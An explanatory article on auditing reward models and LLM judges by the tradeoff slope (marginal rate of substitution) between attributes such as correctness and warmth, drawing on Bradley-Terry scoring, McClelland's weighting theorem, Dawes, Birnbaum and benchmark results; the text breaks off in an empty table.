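# Auditing reward models and LLM judges by how they trade one good against another

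## What are reward models and LLM judges, and what is a tradeoff slope?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data (records of which of two responses someone liked better) and then use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts, without special training, to score a response or pick the better of two. Both are meant to reproduce the preferences of a reference, which may be a group of people, a panel or a written standard.

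Developers mostly check judges by counting how often they agree with the reference. That count shows little about how a judge chooses between two good qualities when they conflict, such as when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder. Economists measure this kind of tradeoff with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a consumer will accept in exchange for losing a unit of another. A judge's scores also imply such a rate. One proposal is for auditors to measure this rate and compare it with the reference's, in addition to counting agreements.

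### From comparisons to scores

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, describe the usual training recipe. For each prompt $x$, a person or an automatic grader compares two responses and labels one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The reward model $r$ then learns to predict those labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors from paired comparisons:

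$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$, which depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of the penalty $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over the labelled pairs. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and keeps growing as it falls further below.

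Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out some strong assumptions behind the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The formula assumes that every response has one fixed true value, that each annotator sees this value through a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. It therefore treats disagreement among annotators as noise around a shared true value. If some annotators care mostly about accuracy and others mostly about tone, the trained model still learns a single compromise between the two.

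Once trained, the scores have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top scorer. Nothing about the language model itself changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores do change it. The language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, produces responses, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that the algorithm maximises as

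$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the training prompts. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model that training began with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting.

LLM judges follow written instructions and need no extra training. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used them on medical tasks. Some judges scored one output against a rubric, others compared two candidates, and others checked facts against a source or assigned a safety label. The rubrics covered factual accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. LLM judges tend to favour the longer answer or the first one in a pair, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, runs every LLM comparison twice with the sides swapped. The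 paper also trains a Bradley-Terry reward model. It notes that an off-the-shelf LLM needs no training data, but a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

### The usual checks

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the reference. But benchmarks vary in format. Malik and colleagues give the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones in most of their tests, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs.

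For judges that hand out grades, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient compares the scores themselves, and rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order in which judge and reference place the responses. Where the verdicts are categories, the common choice is Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

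Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The correction can be large. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because one category dominated the ratings. From these two figures, chance agreement works out to about 0.51.

By these measures, LLM judges do fairly well. Across the healthcare studies that reported each figure, the median agreement with experts was 0.83, the median kappa 0.78 and the median correlation 0.69. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, of which 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80 and 27 then reached the top tier in a kappa analysis. These scores depend heavily on who counts as the reference, though. One medical judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts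 only 51% of the time.

All of these measure overall agreement, using a single figure for how well a judge matches its reference across a test set. Researchers already know that such a figure can miss things. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well 113 reward models did at best-of-N selection. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified the poor ones but did little to distinguish the rest. Some high scorers did little to improve the policy, chiefly when the reward model had been built on a different starting checkpoint (a saved version of a language model) than the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it scores the policy's likely outputs too close together. A wrong tradeoff is a different fault from small gaps between scores,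 and detecting it requires examining what makes the scores change.

### Correctness, warmth and the slope between them

An attribute is a quality of a response that can vary separately from the others, such as correctness, length or warmth. Take answers to medical questions, and let them vary in only two attributes, correctness $c$ and warmth $w$. Both are standardised, so that zero is the average answer and one unit is one standard deviation across the pool of answers. Suppose a panel of doctors is the reference and scores answers as $3c + w$, while the judge scores them as $c + w$. (The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

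All the answers that a judge scores equally form an indifference curve. For this judge, an average answer ($c = 0$, $w = 0$) lies on the same curve as one that is one unit less correct and one unit warmer. The doctors would put those two answers on different curves, because they would want three units of warmth to make up for losing one unit of correctness.

That amount is the tradeoff slope, or marginal rate of substitution: how much of one attribute exactly makes up for losing one unit of another, at a given point. The formula follows from moving a small step along an indifference curve. If a score $S$ depends on attributes $x_i$ and $x_j$, a small change in both alters the score by

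$$dS = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\,dx_j$$

Staying on the curve means $dS = 0$. Solving for the amount of $x_j$ gained per unit of $x_i$ lost gives the slope of $i$ in terms of $j$:

$$\text{slope}_{ij} = -\frac{dx_j}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial S / \partial x_i}{\partial S / \partial x_j}$$

For the doctors, the slope of correctness in terms of warmth is $3/1 = 3$, and for the judge it is $1/1 = 1$. Both scores are linear, so these slopes are the same everywhere. With a curved score, the slope would change from point to point, so the definition has to name the point. If a judge only picks winners and gives no scores, the slope is the amount of warmth that must be added, per small unit of correctness lost, to make the judge equally likely to pick either option again.

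Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A states the bleeding risk clearly but curtly. Answer B is kind and reassuring but vague about the risk.

| | Correctness | Warmth | Doctors' score (3c + w) | Judge's score (c + w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The doctors choose A and the judge chooses B. B is half a unit less correct than A but one unit warmer, so choosing it gains two units of warmth per unit of correctness lost. The judge accepts any ratio above one, while the doctors require three. If B were much warmer, both would choose it, and if it were only slightly warmer than A, both would choose A. They disagree only when the ratio falls between their two slopes, so a test set with few such pairs will barely show the disagreement.

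If one answer is both more correct and warmer than another, any judge that values both attributes will choose it, whatever the judge's slope. The slope matters when the judge chooses among answers on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other answer beats on one attribute without doing worse on the other. The frontier depends on what the language model can write, and the judge's slope determines which answer on it scores highest.

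There is some evidence that correctness and warmth conflict in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five language models to write more warmly, and the models' error rate on medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Two of the models they retrained to be cold and direct showed no comparable loss. Nature published the final version in April 2026 under a slightly milder title, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). These experiments tested models that write answers, so they don't show how a judge would weigh those answers.

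### Why the slope survives a change of scale

Suppose the judge's developer decides to report scores from 0 to 100 and passes $c + w$ through the S-shaped function $100/(1 + e^{-(c+w)})$. Answer A now gets 50 and answer B about 62. The gap of 0.5 has become a gap of 12, but the judge still ranks every pair as before, and its slope is still 1. This holds for any increasing transformation $f$ with a positive derivative. By the chain rule,

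$$\frac{\partial f(S)/\partial x_i}{\partial f(S)/\partial x_j} = \frac{f'(S)\,\partial S/\partial x_i}{f'(S)\,\partial S/\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial S/\partial x_i}{\partial S/\partial x_j}$$

The factor $f'(S)$ appears above and below the line and cancels.

The tradeoff slope is useful because the scale of a reward is largely arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an increasing transformation, since picking the better response requires only the right order. So if one reward model's score falls by 0.4 when an answer loses a unit of correctness and another's falls by 6, we can't interpret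 either number alone or compare the two. The slope compares the fall with how much a unit of warmth changes the same model's score, which gives a figure that an auditor can compare across reward models, or between a reward model and a panel of doctors.

The slope doesn't depend on the score's units, but it does depend on the units of the attributes. If the doctors' answers came from a pool in which warmth varied twice as widely, one standard deviation of warmth would be twice as large and the same doctors would have a slope of 1.5. The slopes of a judge and a reference are therefore comparable only if each attribute is measured on the same scale for both.

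The cancellation also requires the transformation to act on the total score. Developers sometimes train a separate reward model for each property, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add the results. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a balanced response beats a benchmark answer with probability 0.9 on both properties, and a lopsided one does so with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. The summed Bradley-Terry rewards are equal, so the two responses lie on one indifference curve. When Wang and colleagues pass each reward through a function that flattens the gains at the top before adding them, the balanced response scores higher. One unit of either reward made up for one unit of the other in the raw sum, but in the transformed sum, at the lopsided response, one unit of the weaker property's reward makes up for about 55 units of the stronger one's. An auditor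 therefore has to take the slope from the final score that the developer optimises.

### What the proposal asks for

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applied economists' slopes to language-model evaluation. Its leaderboard estimates how much speed or memory trades against a point of accuracy across the competing models, then uses that rate to convert every measurement into accuracy points before averaging them. Users could adjust the weights in the average.

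An audit of tradeoffs would apply the same idea to the judge. The auditor picks two attributes and a point, estimates the judge's slope and the reference's slope there, and reports both next to the agreement figure. For the medical judge, the report would give a slope of 1 for the judge and 3 for the reference. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how LLM judges prioritise attributes, proposes something similar, arguing that judge evaluation should specify how to resolve tradeoffs between attributes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) is perhaps the closest in method. It tests whether a language model's preferences imply one coherent set of dollar values and finds persistent disagreement between types of question. Neither paper compares a judge's slope with a reference slope, and no published study appears to have measured a reward model's slope between two qualities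 of a text and compared it with people's slope at the same point. The proposal therefore combines existing methods and is not yet an established standard.

Pairwise accuracy is still needed alongside the audit, because a judge can have exactly the right slope and still fail to detect that an answer is wrong. A judge that matches the doctors may also be wrong, since the doctors may undervalue warmth and the judge would then undervalue it equally. And the slope may differ from one point to another. *JudgeProfile* fits a single set of weights per judge for simplicity, but warns that judges may weigh attributes differently depending on the query.

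## How can a judge agree with its reference overall and still weigh goods differently?

In the invented medical example, the doctors have a slope of 3 and the judge has a slope of 1. Despite this large difference, they will agree on most pairs of answers if the more correct answers in the pool also tend to be warmer, but they will disagree on many if the more correct answers are usually less warm. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gave a formula for the size of this effect.

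### The same weights in different pools

McClelland's theorem concerns two attributes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both standardised, whose correlation across the pool of options is $r$. The reference scores each option as $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ and the judge scores it as $v x_1 + (1-v) x_2$. Making each pair of weights add up to one only rescales the scores, so the slopes stay as they were. The doctors' weights of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the judge's become 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between the two scores is then

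$$\rho = \frac{1 + (2wv - w - v)(1 - r)}{\sqrt{\left[1 - 2(1-r)\,w(1-w)\right]\left[1 - 2(1-r)\,v(1-v)\right]}}$$

The proof starts from the covariance of the two scores. Since both attributes have a variance of one, it is $wv + (1-w)(1-v) + r\,[w(1-v) + v(1-w)]$, which simplifies to the numerator. The variance of the reference's score is $w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)r$, which simplifies to the bracket containing $w$. The same steps with $v$ give the other bracket.

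For the doctors ($w = 0.75$) and the judge ($v = 0.5$), the formula reduces to

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{4(1+r)}{5+3r}}$$

This gives 0.96 when $r = 0.5$, 0.89 when $r = 0$ and 0.36 when $r = -0.93$. McClelland states the last result as a share of variance: equal weights would account for only 12.4% of the variance in the evaluations of someone whose true weights were 0.75 and 0.25. (That figure uses the exact value $r = 9\pi/4 - 8$, or about −0.931. Rounding to −0.93 first gives 12.7%.)

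Reward-model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, not correlation, but there is a simple conversion if the attributes follow a normal distribution. Draw two answers at random and take the difference between their scores, once with the doctors' weights and once with the judge's. The two differences are also normal and have correlation $\rho$, and the chance that they have the same sign is

$$P(\text{same order}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

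Applying the same formula to $r$ itself gives the share of pairs in which one answer beats the other on both attributes.

| Correlation of correctness and warmth | Correlation of the two scores | Pairs that doctors and judge order alike | Pairs in which one answer is better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 91% | 67% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 85% | 50% |
| −0.93 | 0.36 | 62% | 12% |

The doctors' slope is 3 and the judge's is 1 in every row. Only the pool of answers changes, and this lowers agreement from 91% to 62%. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

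Splitting the doctors' score into two parts shows why. Since $3c + w = 2(c + w) + (c - w)$, the doctors' score is twice the judge's score plus the difference between correctness and warmth. The variance of $c + w$ is $2(1+r)$ and the variance of $c - w$ is $2(1-r)$. When $r = 0.5$, these are 3 and 1, so answers differ mostly in overall quality, which the doctors and the judge both reward. When $r = -0.93$, they are 0.14 and 3.86, so nearly all the variation is in $c - w$, which affects the doctors' score but not the judge's.

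A test set whose good answers are good in every way is therefore little help in measuring the weights. Adding some hard pairs doesn't help much if the benchmark averages over all pairs. Suppose 90% of the pairs come from the pool with $r = 0.5$ and 10% from the pool with $r = -0.93$. The judge then agrees with the doctors on 88% of all pairs. Another judge could have exactly the doctors' weights, misread 12% of the pairs at random, and get the same 88%. The developer would want to fix these two judges in different ways, but can't distinguish them by overall agreement alone.

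A high score on the hard pairs also doesn't show that a judge has the right slope. A judge that ignores warmth altogether ($v = 1$) has an infinite slope, because no amount of warmth makes up for any loss of correctness. Yet in the pool with $r = -0.93$, it orders 94% of pairs as the doctors do. In that pool, an answer that is one unit warmer is nearly always about one unit less correct. The doctors rank the more correct answer higher in such pairs, and so does any judge with a slope well above 1. To tell a slope of 3 from an infinite one, the test set needs pairs in which one answer gains more than three units of warmth for each unit of correctness it loses.

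### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests how they weigh a response's content against its presentation. *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that each prompt has three chosen and three rejected responses, written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown (text with formatting such as headings and bullet points). Comparing every chosen response with every rejected one gives nine pairs. A pair is easy if the chosen response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the chosen response has the simpler style.

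The RM-Bench team tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024 and found that even the leading ones struggled to beat chance when style favored the worse answer. Some later models do far better. The percentages below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reprints that family's results and adds a baseline its authors trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

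| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B baseline | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million training pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The two Qwen3 models are only 1.6 points apart on easy pairs but 15.3 points apart on hard ones. Part of the gap on hard pairs arises because the larger model judges content better, since it also leads by 7.7 points when the styles match. The Gemma baseline's 87.6% on easy pairs does not reveal that it falls below 50% on hard ones, where the more elaborate style outweighed the better content more often than not.

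These accuracies show that style carries too much weight, but they don't measure how much extra formatting makes up for an error of a given size, which an auditor would still need to know. The benchmark also builds in an assumption about the right tradeoff, because it counts the chosen response as correct however plain it looks.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models against a public collection of human votes on chatbot replies. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter reply, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voter 32.8% of the time on average. This figure is low partly because of how the team selected the pairs. Votes are noisy, so using only votes for the shorter reply would lower the agreement rate of even a reward model that weighed length exactly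 as the average voter does.

In a more telling experiment from the same paper, Liu and colleagues edited the final linear layer of each reward model, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. They adjusted the layer to reduce its dependence on one attribute, such as length or confidence, and allowed only adjustments that lowered accuracy on held-out ordinary preference pairs by no more than two percentage points. A single adjustment per model and test set raised the average on the 1,000 conflict pairs from 32.8% to 48.5%. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, it rose from 20.3% to 51.7%. Ordinary accuracy therefore put very little constraint on the weight of length, since two versions of a reward model can be about equally accurate on ordinary pairs and still be 31 points apart where length and human preference conflict.

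Averaging can mislead even among hard pairs. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the five unedited models got 85% on safety prompts and only 26% on chat prompts, but their overall average was 52.5%, which looks like guessing.

### The case for ignoring the weights

A long line of work in psychology and statistics concluded that the weights in a linear formula hardly matter. In 1938 Samuel Wilks proved that, given enough positively correlated variables, almost any weighted sum of them ranks people in nearly the same order. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear formulas with random weights predicted outcomes better than human judges did.

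One study reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) concerned 90 first-year psychology students at the University of Illinois, each described by ten variables such as test scores and ratings from peers. Eighty other students tried to predict their grades from these variables, and their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs to match the direction in which each variable should predict grades. The predictions from these random weights correlated with grades at 0.51 on average, and those from equal weights at 0.60. The best possible weights for that sample reached 0.69, but weights estimated on one part of the data and tested on another reached only 0.57.

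Equal weights beat estimated weights in that last comparison because estimation picks up noise. According to Dawes, estimated weights do better only once there are 15 or 20 observations per variable. This warning also applies to estimating a judge's weights from a small number of verdicts.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, derived how much explained variance is lost when equal weights replace the true coefficients. The proof assumes $k$ uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true coefficients are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and it replaces every coefficient with 0.5. An error of $e$ in one coefficient reduces the explained variance by $e^2$, so the expected loss per predictor is the variance of a uniform distribution of width 0.5, which is 1/48. (Wainer printed 1/96 because the integral omitted the distribution's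 density.) With two predictors, equal weights lose about 4% of the variance on average, and Wainer argued that the loss is even smaller when the predictors are positively correlated.

These results are sound, but they don't show that an auditor can stop after checking that a judge likes both correctness and warmth. A score can be "nearly as good" as the best-fitting one and still order many cases differently. In the Illinois study, the two scores' correlations of 0.60 and 0.69 with grades imply that the equal-weight score and the best-fitting score correlated at about 0.87. Assuming normality, they would order about one pair of students in six differently. Dawes gives the example of $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$, which correlate at 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, even though their slopes, 0.5 and 2, differ by a factor of four.

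The results also depend on how the variables correlate. Wilks assumed that the correlations are positive, and Wainer tells readers to orient their predictors so that they are. Dawes says that the result seems to hold as long as the correlations aren't negative.

### What changes when someone has to choose

McClelland doesn't dispute the equal-weights theorems but objects to applying them to decisions. The theorems concern prediction, where the aim is to get every case roughly right, while the aim in a decision is to find the best option. An admissions committee, for example, needs weights only for applicants with strong test scores and weak grades, or the reverse.

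Among such options the attributes correlate negatively, for two reasons. First, getting more of one good often means getting less of another, as when a faster journey to work costs more. Second, even if test scores and grades rise together across all applicants, they can't do so along the Pareto frontier. With two attributes, any option on the frontier that is better on one must be worse on the other, so the rank correlation there is exactly −1.

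The ordinary correlation $r$ depends on the shape of the frontier. McClelland modelled the frontier with the curves $x_1^a + x_2^a = 1$, in which a larger $a$ means a milder tradeoff. At $a = 1$ the frontier is a straight line and $r = -1$. At $a = 2$ it is a quarter circle and $r = -0.93$, the value in the last row of the table above. At $a = 8$ the tradeoff is almost gone, since some option scores 0.92 out of 1 on both attributes, but $r$ is still −0.73. With $r = -0.73$, the theorem gives a correlation of 0.62 between the doctors' and the judge's scores, and 71% agreement on pairs. McClelland's real cases fall in the same range. Quality and low cost correlated at −0.87 among eight cars on the frontier, and two desirable properties of police ammunition correlated at −0.98.

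The 62% agreement for the quarter circle assumes normally distributed attributes, but points on a curve aren't normally distributed. If answers are spread evenly along the arc, the exact calculation gives 58%. Each scorer rates one point on the arc highest and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. Measured from the end where correctness is highest, that point is at 45 degrees for the judge, the middle of the arc, and at about 18 degrees for the doctors. They disagree when the midpoint of the two answers falls between these points, which happens for 42% of pairs.

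The effect is less obvious with more attributes, and a text has many. If $k$ attributes all correlate equally with one another, that correlation can't go below $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.14 for eight attributes. In McClelland's simulations, the average correlation was close to that limit. Even such mild correlations can matter, because small disagreements across many attributes add up. In the worst case with eight attributes, equal weights account for only 3% of the variance in the true evaluations.

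Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from a case about police ammunition. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably, and critics feared worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on both properties, then weighted the properties equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one in use, and the city adopted it. Dawes takes this to show that choosing the right properties matters more than weighting them.

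McClelland found that a linear score could pick only one of three bullets, whatever the weights. It picked the least injurious bullet if stopping power had a weight below 0.33, the bullet with the most stopping power if the weight was above 0.54, and a compromise bullet in between. Equal weights fall in that middle range, so they did no harm if the city's true weight was also between 0.33 and 0.54. A city whose true weight was 0.7 would have got the wrong bullet and much less of what it wanted.

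Both readings are consistent with the facts. The new bullet beat the old one on both counts, so the switch was an improvement under any sensible weights. The weights mattered only for the choice among the three finalists. Reward models make both kinds of comparison. Much of a standard test set pairs a sound answer with a plainly bad one, which is like comparing the new bullet with the old. Best-of-N selection is more like choosing among the finalists, because once the answers that are worse in every way drop out, the rest lie on the frontier.

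McClelland's case for strongly negative correlations depends on smooth, symmetrical curves with many options along them. McClelland grants that one can construct frontiers where $r$ is as high as zero, and recommends computing the correlation for the actual options instead of assuming it. An auditor with attribute ratings for a pool of answers can do this, then use the theorem to see how much a given difference in weights could affect agreement.

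### When the wrong model correlates better

The theorem assumes that both scores are weighted sums. If a score combines the attributes in some other way, its slope changes from point to point, and a high correlation can hide that too. When Birnbaum (1973) wrote *The Devil Rides Again*, psychologists were deciding whether people add or multiply cues by checking which formula correlated better with people's judgements. The paper gives two small tables of invented, error-free data, and in both the wrong formula correlates better.

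One table holds ratings of how neurotic a patient is, based on two test scores. The first score, $X_1$, runs from 1 to 8 and the second, $X_2$, from 1 to 3. The ratings follow a multiplicative rule exactly:

$$Y = 30 + (X_1 - 6)(4 - X_2)$$

A weighted sum of the two scores correlates with these ratings at 0.930. The standard multiplicative formula of the time, $Y = aX_1^bX_2^c$, correlates at only 0.899. It has the right form but wrongly assumes that zero on each test's scale is a true zero in these data.

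Despite the 0.930, the best-fitting sum and the actual ratings can have very different slopes. The sum gains 2 points per unit of $X_1$ and 1.5 per unit of $X_2$, so its slope, the ratio of the two, is 1.33 everywhere. In the actual ratings, a unit of $X_1$ is worth $4 - X_2$ and a unit of $X_2$ is worth $6 - X_1$. When both scores are 1, the true slope is 3/5, or 0.6. When $X_1$ is 5 and $X_2$ is 1, it is 3. When $X_1$ is 7 or 8, which is a quarter of the table, a higher $X_2$ lowers the rating, but the sum still counts it as a gain.

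The other table holds ratings of how attractive a job is, based on two cues that each take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every doubling of either cue adds exactly one point to the rating, so the cues' effects are additive. A weighted sum of the raw values correlates with the ratings at 0.933, and the multiplicative formula at 0.998. Birnbaum counts this as another case where the wrong model fits better, since an investigator would conclude that people multiply the cues when they actually add the cues' effects.

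For someone interested in tradeoffs, the lesson of the job table is different. The true rating is $14 + \log_2 X_1 + \log_2 X_2$, and its slope is $X_2/X_1$. The multiplicative formula fitted to these data matches the true slope at every point and ranks every job correctly. The weighted sum has a slope of 1 everywhere, although the true slope runs from 1/16 to 16. Here the model with the higher correlation has the right tradeoffs and is wrong only about the scale of the ratings. But in both tables, a model with badly wrong slopes correlates with the data at about 0.93.

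### The test of parallel curves

Birnbaum recommended looking at the pattern of the data instead of a single index of fit. The method came from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who called it functional measurement. The investigator combines every level of one cue with every level of the other, collects a rating for each combination, and plots the ratings against the first cue, with a separate curve for each level of the second. If the cues' effects add, changing the second cue shifts the curve up or down by a fixed amount, so the curves are parallel. The curves needn't be straight, and the investigator doesn't need to know beforehand how much each level is worth, because the average rating at each level provides an estimate.

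In the job table, neighbouring curves stay exactly one point apart. In the neuroticism table, the curves for the lowest and highest values of $X_2$ start 10 points apart and cross at $X_1 = 6$. Straight lines that meet at a single point indicate a multiplicative rule. An analysis of variance can test whether the curves depart from parallel by more than noise would produce.

An auditor could run the test on a judge by writing the same medical answer at several levels of correctness and warmth, having the judge score every combination, and plotting the scores in the same way. If the curves diverge, warmth adds more to the score of some answers than others, and no single pair of weights describes the judge's scores.

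The test depends on the scale of the scores, a weakness that matters particularly for reward models. Converting the medical judge's scores to a range of 0 to 100 with an S-shaped function leaves its slope at 1, but the curves are no longer parallel because they bunch together near 0 and 100. Birnbaum acknowledges the problem in a footnote. If only the order of the ratings is meaningful, curves that fan out don't rule out a simple sum by themselves. Curves that cross do rule it out on any scale, because no increasing change of scale can uncross them.

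Parallel curves also don't show that the judge has the right slope. The doctors' score and the judge's score from the medical example would each pass the test perfectly.

### What slopes imply about rankings

If two scores have the same slope at every point, and both improve in the same direction, they rank all answers identically. To see why, call the scores $S$ and $T$. Equal slopes mean that the partial derivatives of $T$ are those of $S$ multiplied by some factor $k$, and the same direction of improvement means that $k$ is positive. A small step then changes the scores by

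$$dT = k \, dS$$

Along an indifference curve of $S$, $dS = 0$, so $dT = 0$ and the curve is also an indifference curve of $T$. A step that raises $S$ also raises $T$. The argument needs smooth scores that depend only on the measured attributes. It also needs each indifference curve to be in one piece, which holds if both attributes always raise the score and the answers can take any values within a rectangle. The condition about direction is needed because a judge that scored answers as $-3c - w$ would have a slope of 3, just like the doctors, but would reverse their ranking.

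Equal slopes at a few points guarantee much less. Suppose a judge scores answers as $3c + w - c^2$, for values of $c$ below 1.5. Its slope in $c$ is $3 - 2c$, which equals the doctors' slope of 3 only at the average answer, where $c = 0$, so an audit that measured slopes only there would pass this judge. But suppose one answer has $c = 1$ and $w = 0$, and another has $c = 0.5$ and $w = 1$. The doctors choose the more correct answer, scoring it 3 against 2.5, while the judge chooses the warmer one, scoring it 2.25 against 2.

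High agreement doesn't imply equal slopes, as the 91% agreement in McClelland's easiest pool showed. A rise in agreement doesn't mean that the weights have improved, either. In *JudgeProfile*, giving one small judge a written rubric raised its accuracy but moved its fitted weights (the coefficients that best predict its verdicts from the attributes) away from the reference's.

Even 100% agreement only narrows the judge's slope to a range. If a test set contains pairs that offer half a unit of warmth per unit of correctness and pairs that offer four units, but none in between, a judge with a slope of 1 will agree with the doctors on every pair.

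## What happens when a model is optimised against a score with the wrong tradeoff?

On a test set, a judge only ranks existing answers, but an optimiser uses the judge's score to change the answers, so a wrong tradeoff in the score affects what users read. The loss can range from nothing to most of the attainable value, depending on which combinations of correctness and warmth the language model can write.

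### Where the optimiser stops

Suppose the answers on the Pareto frontier satisfy $g(c, w) = 1$, where $g$ rises with both correctness and warmth. A small step along the frontier keeps $g$ constant. By the same algebra that gave the judge's slope, each unit of correctness given up buys $(\partial g/\partial c)/(\partial g/\partial w)$ units of warmth. If this is more than the judge's slope, a step towards warmth raises the score. If it is less, a step towards correctness does. The optimiser can therefore come to rest only where the two rates are equal:

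$$\frac{\partial S/\partial c}{\partial S/\partial w} = \frac{\partial g/\partial c}{\partial g/\partial w}$$

At that point, one of the judge's indifference curves touches the frontier without crossing it. For a weighted sum, the point that satisfies the equation has the highest score if the frontier bulges outwards. If the frontier is straight or curves inwards, the highest score is at one end.

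Suppose the doctors score answers as $3c + w$ and the judge scores them as $c + w$, where $c$ is correctness and $w$ is warmth. Each attribute is scaled to run from 0 at its lowest value on the frontier to 1 at its highest, and the frontier is the quarter circle $c^2 + w^2 = 1$. Giving up a small amount of correctness then gains $c/w$ times as much warmth. The doctors' best answer is where $c/w = 3$, at about (0.95, 0.32), and they give it 3.16. The judge's best answer is where $c/w = 1$, at about (0.71, 0.71), and the doctors give it 2.83. Optimising against the judge therefore loses about 11% of the attainable value. McClelland works through the same case and adds that optimising against a judge with the doctors' weights reversed, $c + 3w$, would lose 40%.

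The baseline for these percentages is an answer with zero on both attributes. If the baseline is instead the worst answer on the frontier, which the doctors score 1, the first loss is 15%.

Now suppose the frontier is the straight line $c + w = 1$, where giving up one unit of correctness always gains one unit of warmth. The doctors would need three units of warmth to give up one of correctness, so they choose the most correct answer, (1, 0), and score it 3. A judge with weights of 0.49 on correctness and 0.51 on warmth has a slope of 0.96, so every step towards warmth raises its score and the optimiser ends at (0, 1). The doctors score that answer 1, a loss of two thirds. Swapping the judge's two weights gives a slope of 1.04, which is also far from 3, but the optimiser then ends at (1, 0) and nothing is lost.

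### When a wrong slope does little harm

The optimiser stops where $(c/w)^{a-1}$ equals the judge's slope on McClelland's frontiers $c^a + w^a = 1$, with $a$ above 1. The table gives the share of the doctors' attainable score that optimising against each of three judges would lose.

| Frontier | Equal weights (slope 1) | Weights reversed (slope 1/3) | Warmth ignored (infinite slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
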